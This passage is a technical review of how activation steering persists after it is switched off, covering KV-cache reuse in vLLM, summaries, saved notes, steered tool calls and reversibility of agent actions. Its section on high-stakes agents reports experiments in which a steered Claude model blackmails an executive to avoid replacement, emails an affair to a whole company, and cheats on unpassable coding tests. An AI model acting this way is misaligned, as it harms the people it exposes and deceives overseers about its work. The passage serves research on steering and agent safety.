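The evidence on what happens after steering is removed covers only a single answer or one further turn. Studies of longer conversations mostly test steering that stays on or an instruction given once, so they can only suggest limits on what would happen after steering is switched off.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the longest test in which steering stayed on. Its method starts from a difference of means and filters out directions along which other concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, including islands and mathematics, in 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method, keeping the KV cache throughout. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives the results as shares of replies in the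 first three turns and in the last three.

| Condition | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering, left on | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Difference-of-means steering, left on | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt, left in place | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The combined scores of both steering methods fell as the replies became less fluent, though the concept didn't fade. The difference-of-means method eventually produced loops of repeated text. With the system prompt, the model kept writing fluently but gradually dropped the concept.

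If an operator had stopped the better method halfway through, the share of replies on concept at the end would presumably have been somewhere between the unsteered 2% and the continuously steered 98%. The loops might also continue after the vector is removed, because models tend to copy text already in their context. The study never removed the vector or rebuilt the cache, so it can't show whether the loops would continue, or whether the old text or the old cache did more to cause them.

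In the *DIAL* experiment described earlier, a concept requested only in the user's first message had faded to the unsteered level by turn 10. If even an explicit request can lose its influence that quickly, the replies from one steered turn may well lose theirs too.

That guess applies only to manner and topic, not to a specific claim that a later task needs, such as the notice period. Even for manner, the comparison isn't a strict upper limit, because steering can produce much stronger wording than a request does. A written instruction also sometimes lasts longer. In the 20-turn test, the system prompt asked for the concept "throughout your responses", and 71% of replies still expressed it at the end.

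Steering that stays on doesn't always alter every token. DIAL changes an activation only if it falls short of a threshold. A version trained on a broader set of instructions altered 12% to 67% of tokens at a low setting and 77% to 99% at a high one. Altering fewer tokens should directly alter fewer cache entries, although later tokens would still pick up some of the change through attention. DIAL also keeps a record of the 16 most recent edited activations and uses it to choose the next edit. An operator who turns DIAL off and later on again would have to clear that record as well as the KV cache.

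Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared selective and uniform steering over several turns in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used one copy of Llama-3.3-70B as an assistant, with a system prompt to hide its mistakes or be dismissive, and an unsteered copy as the user. They steered the assistant towards honesty for 5 turns in 20 scenarios, or towards compassion for 10 turns in 40 conversations. If an activation lies on the wrong side of a boundary, one of their selective methods moves it to a target value and the other reflects it across the boundary.

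All three methods restored the desired behaviour and maintained it while steering stayed on. Uniform steering produced the most repetition, both within replies and from one turn to the next, and its replies gradually became less coherent over the 10-turn conversations. The reflecting method produced the least repetition. Unsteered conversations also became more repetitive as they went on, so the vector was adding to repetition that happens anyway.

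This set-up would suit a switch-off test, which the researchers didn't run. The bad system prompt stays in the conversation throughout, so the assistant would be dishonest if it had never been steered. If an operator removed the vector after the third turn, the conversation would contain both an instruction to deceive and the model's own three honest replies. If the assistant then lied immediately, that would mean its honesty had depended on the vector being on. If it stayed honest, rebuilding the cache without steering would test whether the text of those replies was enough to keep it honest. In some scenarios it might be, because an assistant that has already admitted a mistake has less to hide.

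## Shared caches, summaries and saved memory

Steering can also affect other conversations. A server can reuse activations cached during steering for another user's request, and an agent can load summaries and notes written during steering into sessions where the steering vector was never on.

### How a server recognises a shared opening

Many requests to a service begin with the same words, such as a company's system prompt. *GraniKV* (2026) cites production traces in which these openings were up to 23,000 tokens long and 85% to 97% of prompt tokens were shared. Reusing the stored keys and values for such an opening is called prefix caching. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) estimates that a graphics card with room for 15 simultaneous requests of 4,096 tokens could fit up to 139 if 90% of every prompt were a shared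 opening.

vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models. It has had prefix caching on by default since version 0.6.0, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). It divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and labels each full block with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives the recipe, which for block n is

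Hₙ = hash(Hₙ₋₁, tokens in block n, extras)

The first component of a block's hash is the hash of the previous block, called the parent hash. Because each hash includes the parent hash, a match at block n means that all the earlier tokens match too.

The extras cover cases where the tokens alone aren't enough. For example, two different images appear in the prompt as the same placeholder tokens, so vLLM adds a hash of each image. It also adds the ID of any adapter, since an adapter changes the weights that produce the keys and values. The last extra is a salt, a string that an operator attaches to a request so that only requests with the same salt can reuse its blocks.

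A steering vector can also change the keys and values, as the derivation of cache residue showed, but vLLM's documentation lists no steering setting among the extras. According to the same page, prefix caching doesn't change the model's outputs. This is true only if everything that affects a block's keys and values also affects its hash.

### Four blocks of a system prompt

Suppose the office assistant's system prompt is 64 tokens long, or four blocks of 16, and the server has just restarted with an empty cache. The first request arrives with the vector on at every token, so the server computes four steered blocks and stores them under H₁ to H₄. The next request comes from a different employee, with steering off. It opens with the same 64 tokens, so it produces the same four hashes. Unless the steering software prevents it, the server will reuse all four steered blocks, and the second employee's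 conversation will start with cache residue even though steering was never on in that conversation.

Conversely, if an unsteered request arrives first, a later steered request reuses its four clean blocks and skips the computation that the vector was supposed to change. The system prompt then goes unsteered, and the intervention is weaker than the operator intended. A method that steers only generated tokens would leave the system prompt's blocks clean in either order.

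This is an inference from the design and doesn't show how large the effect would be. Nobody appears to have measured it with a steering vector.

The altered blocks could last a long time. When a request ends, vLLM keeps its blocks and discards the least recently used ones only when it needs the space. Blocks from a popular system prompt are reused often, so they can stay in the cache indefinitely. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user describes a model that kept repeating itself until a slight change to the system prompt stopped it. The user suspected the prefix cache and found a way to turn it off but no way to set an expiry time. The case is weak evidence that the cache caused the repetition, because the new wording may have stopped it by itself.

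### Why resending the text may not rebuild the cache

A chat application resends the whole conversation with every request, but the unsteered model may not recompute all of it, because prefix caching also covers the model's own replies. While the model generates a reply, vLLM adds each block to the cache once the block is full.

Suppose the office conversation is 800 tokens long, or 50 full blocks, when the operator switches steering on. The manager's question about the notice period and the assistant's reply add 100 tokens, all processed under steering. These fill blocks 51 to 56, with four tokens left over. The operator then sets α to zero, and the manager's next message adds 20 tokens.

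The application now sends all 920 tokens. The server finds matches for the first 56 blocks, which hold 896 tokens, and computes only the last 24 tokens, so it still reads the steered turn almost entirely from the old cache. The first 16 of the newly computed tokens complete block 57. The model computed this block with steering off, but the block is still somewhat affected by the steered blocks before it. The server stores it under an ordinary hash.

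Resending the text therefore doesn't always make the server recompute it. Sometimes it will, because the server may have discarded the old blocks or sent the request to another machine. An application that edits the history, for example by removing the model's hidden reasoning, also changes the hashes from that point on, so the old blocks after the edit no longer match.

A salt could solve the problem within one server. The salt goes into the hash of the first block and, because each block's hash depends on the one before it, changes all the later hashes too. An operator could give each combination of vector, strength, layers and positions its own salt and send unsteered requests without one. After steering is switched off, the server could still reuse the 50 clean blocks from before the steered turn, if they were still cached, and would recompute everything after them.

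But a salted request can't reuse the clean blocks either, so the server has to process the earlier 800 tokens again. If the method steers every prompt token, it now steers 900 tokens instead of 100, and an operator who had tuned α without a salt might have to tune it again.

### What the steering add-ons do

Several add-ons bring steering to vLLM. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets each request specify where and how to steer, and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of two earlier tools. Its account of how the software applies a vector doesn't cover prefix caching. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that can change the steering method, strength, layers and vector for each request. The paper doesn't cover prefix caching either.

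vLLM processes tokens from several requests together in a batch. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, identifies which tokens belong to which request and steers only the intended ones. This prevents a vector from leaking into another request in the same batch, but it doesn't by itself prevent a later request from reusing the steered blocks. The plug-in's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, lists limitations in the range of techniques it supports, but none involving the cache.

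This doesn't prove that the add-ons mix steered and unsteered blocks, since their code might turn off prefix caching or change the hashes. One hint of a conflict is that EasySteer's tool for extracting activations doesn't yet support prefix caching, according to SourcePulse's third-party summary, *EasySteer by ZJU-REAL*. A likely reason is that a server that reuses a block never computes the activations the tool is meant to collect. A researcher would notice the missing data, but could much more easily miss the same conflict in steering, because a steered request that reuses unsteered blocks still produces a normal-looking answer.

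### Experiments with caches from another model

Adapters provide the closest test of what happens when one configuration reads another's cache. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied stores that share cached activations among several servers in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*. vLLM's own cache keeps each adapter's entries separate, but all three of the shared-store connectors they audited for vLLM drop both the adapter's ID and the salt from the key. Salting steered requests therefore wouldn't protect a company that uses one of these stores.

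The researchers trained two adapters to classify reviews, one with the correct labels and one with the labels reversed. The reversed adapter gave the reversed label for 94 of 100 short reviews when it used its own cache, but for only 64 when it used the other adapter's cache of the same text.

In a related test, taking only the first 33 tokens from the other adapter's cache lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and taking all 220 lowered it no further. A 64-token system prompt may therefore be long enough to matter.

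The effect was smaller in larger models. Song and colleagues also built the two opposite rules into full copies of each model and compared accuracy on 300 reviews:

| Model | Own cache | Other version's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.7% | 94.3% |

The difference for the largest model was not statistically significant. These tests were also close to worst cases, because the two versions disagreed about every answer. When a base model supplied the cache for its instruction-tuned version, accuracy stayed at 94%. Song and colleagues didn't test a steering vector, which might do less damage than a reversed adapter, or more if it is strong.

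Restarting a server may not help either. A restart empties the local cache, so the server looks up every request in the shared store. In their test with a store full of entries from an old model version, a newly started server received old entries for all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%. The researchers' fix adds the adapter, weight precision, model version, cache format and salt to the shared key, which changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds. Steering isn't on the list, but the design allows adding any setting that has a stable identifier.

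The error from reusing an old cache also depends on where in the network the change is made. In *CacheReforge* (2026), 32 successive updates to an adapter raised a model's score from 53.84% to 58.79% when the server recomputed the cache, but only to 54.75% when it kept the old one. Some updates caused almost no error because they barely affected the part of the computation that fills the cache. This fits the earlier result that a vector added after the final layer leaves the cache unchanged.

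A cache can also carry the way a model interpreted its instructions. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base to find a value in a long list and return only that value. The base model typically repeated the question and scored 0%. When the researchers gave it the cache that its instruction-trained successor had computed for the same list and instructions, it answered correctly 91% of the time on prompts of about 2,000 tokens, with its own weights unchanged.

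This matters for a steered system prompt, which is mostly instructions. The stored blocks might preserve how the steered model interpreted those instructions, and an unsteered model that reuses the blocks might then follow that interpretation. But two training stages can differ far more than a steered and an unsteered run, and the effect of reusing a cache varied widely. On the longest lists, an older cache lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 55% to 13%, while a larger DeepSeek model was just as accurate with either cache.

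### Summaries written from steered text

Suppose the harness replaces the office assistant's conversation with a summary after steering is switched off but before the assistant sends the e-mail. The summary might be: "The cleaning contract has a 30-day notice period. The manager wants to cancel it."

The summary includes the steered conclusion but omits the two contracts that cast doubt on it. It also doesn't show where the conclusion came from, since a statement in a summary looks the same whether it came from a signed contract or a guess.

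Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary, which changes the tokens after the system prompt. Their hashes no longer match the cached blocks, so the server has to compute new keys and values. Compacting the conversation after switching steering off should therefore remove most of the cache residue while keeping the text carry-over in condensed form. The residue can still affect the summary, because the model reads the old cache while writing it. Any system prompt blocks cached under steering would also remain.

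Steering can distort the summary of a conversation even if it was active only while the model was compacting the conversation. For example, a model steered with a confidence vector might summarise "two unsigned versions, one with 30 days and one with 90" as "30 days". A log of steered replies would not record this steering unless it also covered the summarising step.

These examples are hypothetical, but ordinary agents fail in similar ways. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. They warn that a summary can score well on general recall even though it has lost the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. An old summary can also override fresh evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more readily. One study they cite found that standard retrieval systems returned outdated facts 15% to 40%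 of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing. The errors they discuss come from lossy summaries, outdated records and deliberate attacks, not from steering, so they don't show how often a steered judgement would survive.

### Notes that load in a later session

When the office assistant loads its notes file next week, its context will include the 30-day claim that it wrote under steering. This will happen even though the new conversation contains no steered reply, α has been zero throughout, and the server may have discarded the old cache.

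A note may be harder to question than a reply in the conversation, because the manager's original question and the two contracts are gone, and the file loads before anyone has asked about the cleaning firm. If the assistant uses the figure in a new document and then summarises that document, there are more copies to find. Ding and colleagues describe this as a general problem with deletion, since many systems remove a record from one place but leave the summaries and other records derived from it.

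They recommend asking, among other things, where each stored item came from, who may use it, and whether it is evidence, a preference or an instruction. For the note about the contract, a useful record would give the source file, the conversation turn and the value of α at the time. An operator could then find every note written under steering. The record would have to stay attached when the agent merges or rewrites its notes, because such information often gets lost at that stage.

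### Steering used as memory

In the cases so far, the lasting effects of steering were accidental. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tried to produce them deliberately by storing what a user said as a steering vector and adding the vector back in a later session, without keeping the text.

To store "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle ran a model on a few ordinary follow-up messages, once with that sentence before them and once with a reference text in its place. It saved the difference between the two sets of late-layer activations as a vector, which served as the memory. In a new session, the program compared the conversation's topic with those of the stored memories and added a memory's vector only if the topics matched. The experiment tested 41 facts and preferences on two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

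With the topic check, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts matched the replies without the memory word for word, compared with 6% to 10% when the check was not used.

When a task required a stored fact, such as the name of the user's dog, the models used it correctly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the sentence stating the fact was in the conversation. Raising the strength made them say the name more often, but mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

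General leanings, such as being vegetarian or getting up early, did better. Jumle scored each reply as 1 if it was coherent and suited the user, −1 if it was coherent but went against the user's preference, and 0 otherwise. At moderate strength, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, while putting the sentence in the conversation raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At twice that strength, the original judge, a language model, rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. The result failed Jumle's preregistered test, although a majority of three judges from other model families found a clear benefit at the higher strength.

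A stored dislike could steer the model toward the thing disliked. When the reference for a dislike of jazz was "I'm a huge jazz fan", the memory steered replies away from jazz. When the reference was a set of similar dislikes, such as rock or pop, the difference mostly captured the concept of jazz, and the larger model recommended jazz classics. This happened for every dislike tested, though each model had only seven or eight. So even a vector that is stored unchanged may not have the effect its maker intended.

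Jumle's explanation is that attention recomputes what a sentence implies for each new question, while a stored vector is a fixed average over a few earlier questions. An average can retain a general preference, but not a fact that matters only for particular questions. A follow-up test on two small models supports this. Changing the activation where the user had stated the dog's name switched the model's answer completely, while the same change at the word "dog" in the question had no effect.

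For the office assistant, this suggests that replaying a confidence vector could make the model more willing to commit in a new session but is unlikely to carry over the 30-day figure. To use the figure, the model would need to attend to it in the conversation, the cache or a loaded note. Replaying a vector is also new steering rather than a leftover effect, so an agent with this kind of memory may still be steered when the operator's α is set to zero.

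### Finding the decisions that used a bad record

If someone discovers that the notice period in the notes file is wrong, they can easily correct the line, but it is harder to find out what the assistant has already done because of the error.

Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works (6%) offered any way to roll back an agent's state, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. The 27 include works on restoring a stored record, offsetting the completed steps of an unfinished task, and reversing an effect outside the system. The researchers think the last is rarer than the total suggests. Their collection includes surveys and benchmarks as well as working systems, and they don't present it as complete, so the 6% is not an estimate of how many deployed agents can undo a mistake.

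A few memory systems borrow ideas from computer operating systems, moving records between short-term and long-term storage in explicit steps that could support saved checkpoints. According to Ding and colleagues, however, these systems don't link a stored record to the decisions that relied on it. Restoring last week's notes would remove the 30-day figure but wouldn't show that the assistant had used it to cancel a contract.

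The agent has to record that link when it acts. The entry for the e-mail to the cleaning firm would need to identify the reply or note the notice period came from. If the entry contains only the time, the recipient and the message, someone has to work out the link later, perhaps after a summary has replaced the conversation that would have explained it.

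## Tool calls and actions that cannot be undone

In a chat, slightly stronger steering usually changes the wording slightly. But a tool call is either made or not, so a small change in the model's activations can determine whether, for example, an e-mail is sent. The effects of the call remain after the operator sets the steering strength α to zero.

### From a shift in activations to a call

Many models begin every tool call with a special marker token. When such a model starts its reply, the choice between calling a tool and answering directly comes down to whether the first token is this marker or an ordinary word. The model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. Let m be the marker's score minus the score of the best ordinary word, and suppose that steering changes this margin by about αg. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the model calls a tool when

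m + αg > 0

As α rises, the margin changes smoothly, but the action changes all at once, when the margin crosses zero. Drawing tokens at random softens the step. If only the two candidates matter, the probability of a call is

1 / (1 + exp(−(m + αg)))

In an invented example with a margin of −3, the model calls the tool about 5% of the time. A shift of 4 raises this to 73%, and a shift of 6 raises it to 95%. If the margin starts at −10, a shift of 4 raises the probability to only about 0.2%. The effect of steering on an action therefore depends heavily on how likely the model already was to take it.

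Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured such a shift in Qwen3-8B using pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations at one layer and the last prompt token. Adding it on held-out "discuss" requests raised the marker's average score from 25.1 to 32.5 and the share of replies that began with a tool call from 0% to 100%.

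The researchers had kept only pairs that showed a clean contrast, so a complete switch is less surprising. But the same direction, rescaled, also controlled e-mail calls. In 100 new pairs of requests, adding it started a call every time and subtracting it prevented one every time. These tests measured only the first token, so they show that the model started a call, not that it sent a finished message.

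The vector was less reliable in realistic sessions. Gong and colleagues tested it on customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, with at least 5,000 tokens of history and 16 to 43 tools. Adding the vector produced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of the decisions.

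### Choosing a tool with one word

Steering can also change which tool the model calls. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each of 15 tools and used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering vector. They added it once, at the last prompt token, and the model wrote the whole call with steering off. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the call switched to the target tool for 56% to 78% of tool pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models called the target tool in at most 1% of cases.

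As the researchers increased the steering strength, the activations moved gradually from resembling one tool's average to resembling the other's, but the tool call changed in a single step. This happened in all twelve combinations of model and tool pair that they plotted.

In the main experiment, the researchers added the vector at the last layer, where it can't alter the cache. It could only change the first token of the tool's name, and the rest of the call followed from that token. For example, when they steered a weather request towards a tool called get_news, the first token was "get", which the model would have written anyway, so it went on to write get_weather. None of the eight models switched between two tools whose names began with "get".

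A single steered token can determine what the harness does next, even without cache residue. Some models also changed the details of the call to suit the wrong tool. When Gemma 3 4B was steered from a translation tool to a music player, it turned "Translate hello to French" into a request to play a song called "hello". The models adapted in a similar way when the researchers supplied the other tool's name instead of steering, so this part of the effect is ordinary text carry-over.

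The method never switched a call between send_email and send_message, whose vectors were nearly parallel. In tests on real tools, each with 30 pairs, its success rate ranged from 47% to 77% for an airline's tools and from 23% to 37% for a broader collection.

### Turning tool use up and down

In August 2026, Chen, Siu and colleagues showed in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* that one direction can control how often a model uses tools. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely Qwen3-4B was to begin its answer with a tool call, and subtracted the mean activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the mean for the highest-ranked. They added the resulting vector at one layer, at every token position. As the strength rose from −2 to +3, the call rate rose from near zero to between 0.79 and 1.0, depending on whether the model had a search tool, a calculator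 or a Python interpreter. At +3, the model began to produce malformed calls in one of the three set-ups.

The method also worked on four other models. Without steering, the five models' call rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.83. A steering strength of −2 brought all five rates to zero, while +2 brought four of them to 1.00 and Qwen3-4B's to 0.82. The vector had little effect on which tool the models chose. At +2, Qwen3-4B sent all its calls on factual questions to the search tool and 99% of its calls on arithmetic to the calculator.

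These three tools do little lasting harm in an experiment, but the researchers also tested the vector on an e-mail tool that they had not used to construct it. The tool description given to the model included a statement that sending an e-mail is irreversible. Steering at −2 lowered the log-probability of starting a call by 22.4 on average, which corresponds to dividing the probability by about five billion. The researchers tested only suppression here, but the results of Gong and colleagues suggest that steering can also start e-mail calls.

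Steering can also reverse individual decisions about whether to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (May 2026) asked models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got at least one answer wrong. Where a model had skipped a necessary call or made an unnecessary one, they steered it towards the opposite decision. Across two models, this worked in 94.5% to 100% of cases on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on factual questions. They tried several steering strengths before reporting these figures. Every reversal was a correction, so the figures don't show how easily steering would turn a good decision into a bad one.

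The same researchers found that a decision about tools can also persist as text. When models first had to state whether they needed a tool, most then followed their own answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrote "no" for all 817 factual questions and then made no calls. Across models and tasks, having to answer first changed whether the model called a tool on 18% to 49% of questions. If a steered assistant writes that it doesn't need to check a document, the model may therefore leave it unchecked in later turns, even after steering is switched off.

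A missing call can do as much damage as an unwanted one. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested this in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026). Models had to begin each step with a heading such as "Search" or "AskUser", and the vector acted only at the token that opens the heading. On vague requests, steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's clarifying questions from 3.77 to 1.32 per task, and its score for summarising what the user wanted fell from 70.2 to 55.2. The transcript doesn't record that the model left out a question, so an operator who later searches it for steered actions won't find the omission.

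### Steered agents in high-stakes settings

The most consequential actions in these experiments come from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions to get a vector representing that emotion concept. The experiments test whether these concepts influence the model's behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that it feels anything.

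In one scenario, the model works as an e-mail assistant at a company. It learns from the inbox that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers applied steering throughout the scenario and measured its strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
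|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |

Stronger steering sometimes lowered the blackmail rate because the model revealed the affair instead. At twice the strength, steering away from calm often led the model to e-mail the whole company rather than threaten Kyle. Strong steering towards anger led to the same kind of disclosure. This is worse than blackmail, despite the lower measured rate, because a message to the whole company can't be taken back, whereas a threat leaves the secret with only a few people.

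A second experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the model was steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when it was steered towards it at the same strength. In one task, which asked for a very fast function to add up a list, the model cheated in 30% of unsteered runs and in all runs steered towards "desperate" at 0.05. The example transcript from those steered runs shows no sign of emotion, so a reader would have little reason to suspect steering.

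Steering can also improve agents' behaviour. Herbster and colleagues found that their honesty vector suppressed deception by agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which some players have to hide their role.

These experiments show what steering can make an agent do, but none of them switched steering off partway through, so they don't show how the agent behaves afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that the model maintains an emotion as continuous internal activity. Instead, emotion concepts seemed to become active again whenever they were relevant to the next few words, possibly because the model attended to earlier parts of the conversation. If so, any desperation left after steering is switched off would have to come from the text and the cache.

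### How tool results bring the effect back

Text and cached activations carry steering forward inside the session. An action can also carry it out of the session and back in:

steered reply → unsteered action → changed world → tool result → later unsteered reply

Only the first item needs a steering vector. The harness adds the tool result to the context like any other result, and the model can reasonably treat it as fact.

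Tool results left in the context after a steered run are often true, which makes this path different from ordinary text carry-over. In the list-adding task, one steered run produced a function that checks about ten numbers and then assumes that the rest follow the same pattern, and it passed the tests. If an operator had then switched steering off, the unsteered model would have read a true report that all tests had passed, and might reasonably have used the function elsewhere. The function would then have returned a wrong total, with no error message, for a list that broke the pattern after the numbers it checked.

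Tool calls made under steering can also add useful information to the model's context. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3-4B run live searches, its accuracy on obscure factual questions rose from 0.29 with no searches to 0.56 with about 1.1 searches per question. Steering prompted the searches, but the results supplied information the model lacked, and they would presumably still help if steering stopped once they arrived. An operator who deleted everything that resulted from steering would delete this information too.

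Steering can also mislead a model by influencing which true results it sees. If a steered assistant opens only the 30-day version of a contract, everything it reads about that version is accurate. After steering is switched off, the model can reason correctly but from a one-sided set of documents.

Suppose the cleaning firm replies to the e-mail that the office assistant sent after the switch-off, saying that the signed contract requires 90 days' notice, not 30. The firm will stop cleaning on the date given but will charge for the full period.

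The manager asks the assistant to update the budget. The assistant reads the cleaning firm's reply, enters the two extra months of charges and suggests looking for a replacement cleaner. This is sensible, and a never-steered assistant that found the same reply in the inbox would do the same. Comparing the two assistants on this history would show no difference, but the company would still be paying for two months of cleaning it won't get.

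The firm's reply also corrects the assistant's mistake by giving the true notice period. The results of an action can therefore undermine a steered claim as well as reinforce it, but here the correction arrives only after the action has taken effect.

### Exact inverses, compensation and neither

People use "undo" for at least two different things. An exact inverse restores the earlier state, so that carrying out an action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ leaves everything as it was:

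a⁻¹(a(state)) = state

Compensation leads to a different state that the people affected can accept, like a refund minus a fee. Some actions have neither.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) turns these distinctions into four classes, adapted from older work on database transactions. Class I covers actions that don't change the outside world, such as reading a file. Class R actions have an exact inverse, and class K actions can be compensated. Class X covers actions that cannot be compensated or would take too many resources to compensate. Class I is called "idempotent", which is a little misleading because the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Entering a date in a spreadsheet cell fits that description but still changes the spreadsheet.

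Zhai and colleagues conclude that some negative effects depend on the actions available to an agent and not on its skill. For example, a better model can't unsend a delivered e-mail. They propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that fall into classes I and R. If the office assistant can search, read files, write files and send e-mail, its ratio is 3/4. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because it counts each tool once however often the agent uses it, and a single e-mail can matter more than a hundred file searches.

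Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels and set a stricter standard for exact restoration:

- R0: the action has no outside effect.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: the effect is irreversible.

An action counts as R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Delivering content to outsiders on purpose always counts as R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

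Similarly, in classical automated planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state before it, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*. Their system, also called POLAR, looks for such a sequence before an agent acts and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets the highest scores. A conditional inverse counts only while its condition holds, and compensation loses points for whatever it fails to restore. An action that irreversibly uses something up or has an external side effect scores zero.

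A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step. For example, if restoring a spreadsheet scored 0.95 and cancelling an order scored 0.72 (both invented scores), the sequence would score 0.72, and POLAR would block it because that is below its threshold of 0.80. If the sequence also included a step that scored zero, it would score zero, however easy the other steps were to reverse.

Kang and colleagues stress that finding an inverse sequence doesn't prove that recovery would succeed. People wrote the rules by hand for each set of tools. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area, mainly for weaker models on airline tasks, and stronger models often did worse with it. Those scores measured whether agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the system prevented.

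### Five actions compared

The table applies the three sets of definitions to five actions. Some entries are examples from the papers, and the others are interpretations of the papers' rules.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private draft | R | R1, if the old version is saved | Exact inverse |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | R | R1, or R3 if only an administrator can restore it | Inverse, on condition that the backup exists |
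| Making a payment that the recipient can refund | K, or X once settled | R2, if the full cost is known and limited | Compensation |
| Sending an e-mail to another firm | K | R4 | External side effect, score 0 |
| Disclosing a secret | X | R4 | External side effect, score 0 |

An edit to a draft is easy to undo, provided that nobody has relied on the edited version. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on who is trying to undo it. A company may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup when its assistant cannot, so an agent that deletes the file because "there is a backup" is relying on someone else's work.

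Refunding a payment doesn't cancel bank fees, late charges or anything the recipient did in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn that the existence of a refund doesn't by itself show that the consequences are limited. *Revisable by Design* treats a settled payment as irreversible, which seems too strict, since businesses often refund settled payments. In both schemes, the class depends on the terms of the particular payment and can't be determined from the tool's name.

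The schemes disagree most about the e-mail. Zhai and colleagues consider it compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi consider it irreversible because the recipient has read it. Both classifications are reasonable, since Zhai and colleagues consider whether the task can still reach an acceptable outcome, and Waghmare and Sufi consider whether anyone can recall the information. The notice to the cleaning firm contained nothing confidential, so promptly withdrawing it might prevent most of the damage. If the assistant had attached the staff salary list, a correction would help very little.

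Even careful reviewers find these classes hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi compiled draft ratings for 536 tools from 20 servers and labelled 115 of the tools irreversible. One of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, agreeing with the draft on only 75 and choosing a stricter rating for 67. Many of the disagreements concerned who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

### Undoing an action after others have worked on it

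A successful undo can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and in some tests a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's change in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of edits removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merging method left the file alone so a person could decide.

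A similar problem occurred in shared code. An agent saved a change, and then a colleague saved another. A command meant to undo the agent's change removed the colleague's from the current history instead. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it later. The database then looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check that compared only its starting and final states would have missed the lost row.

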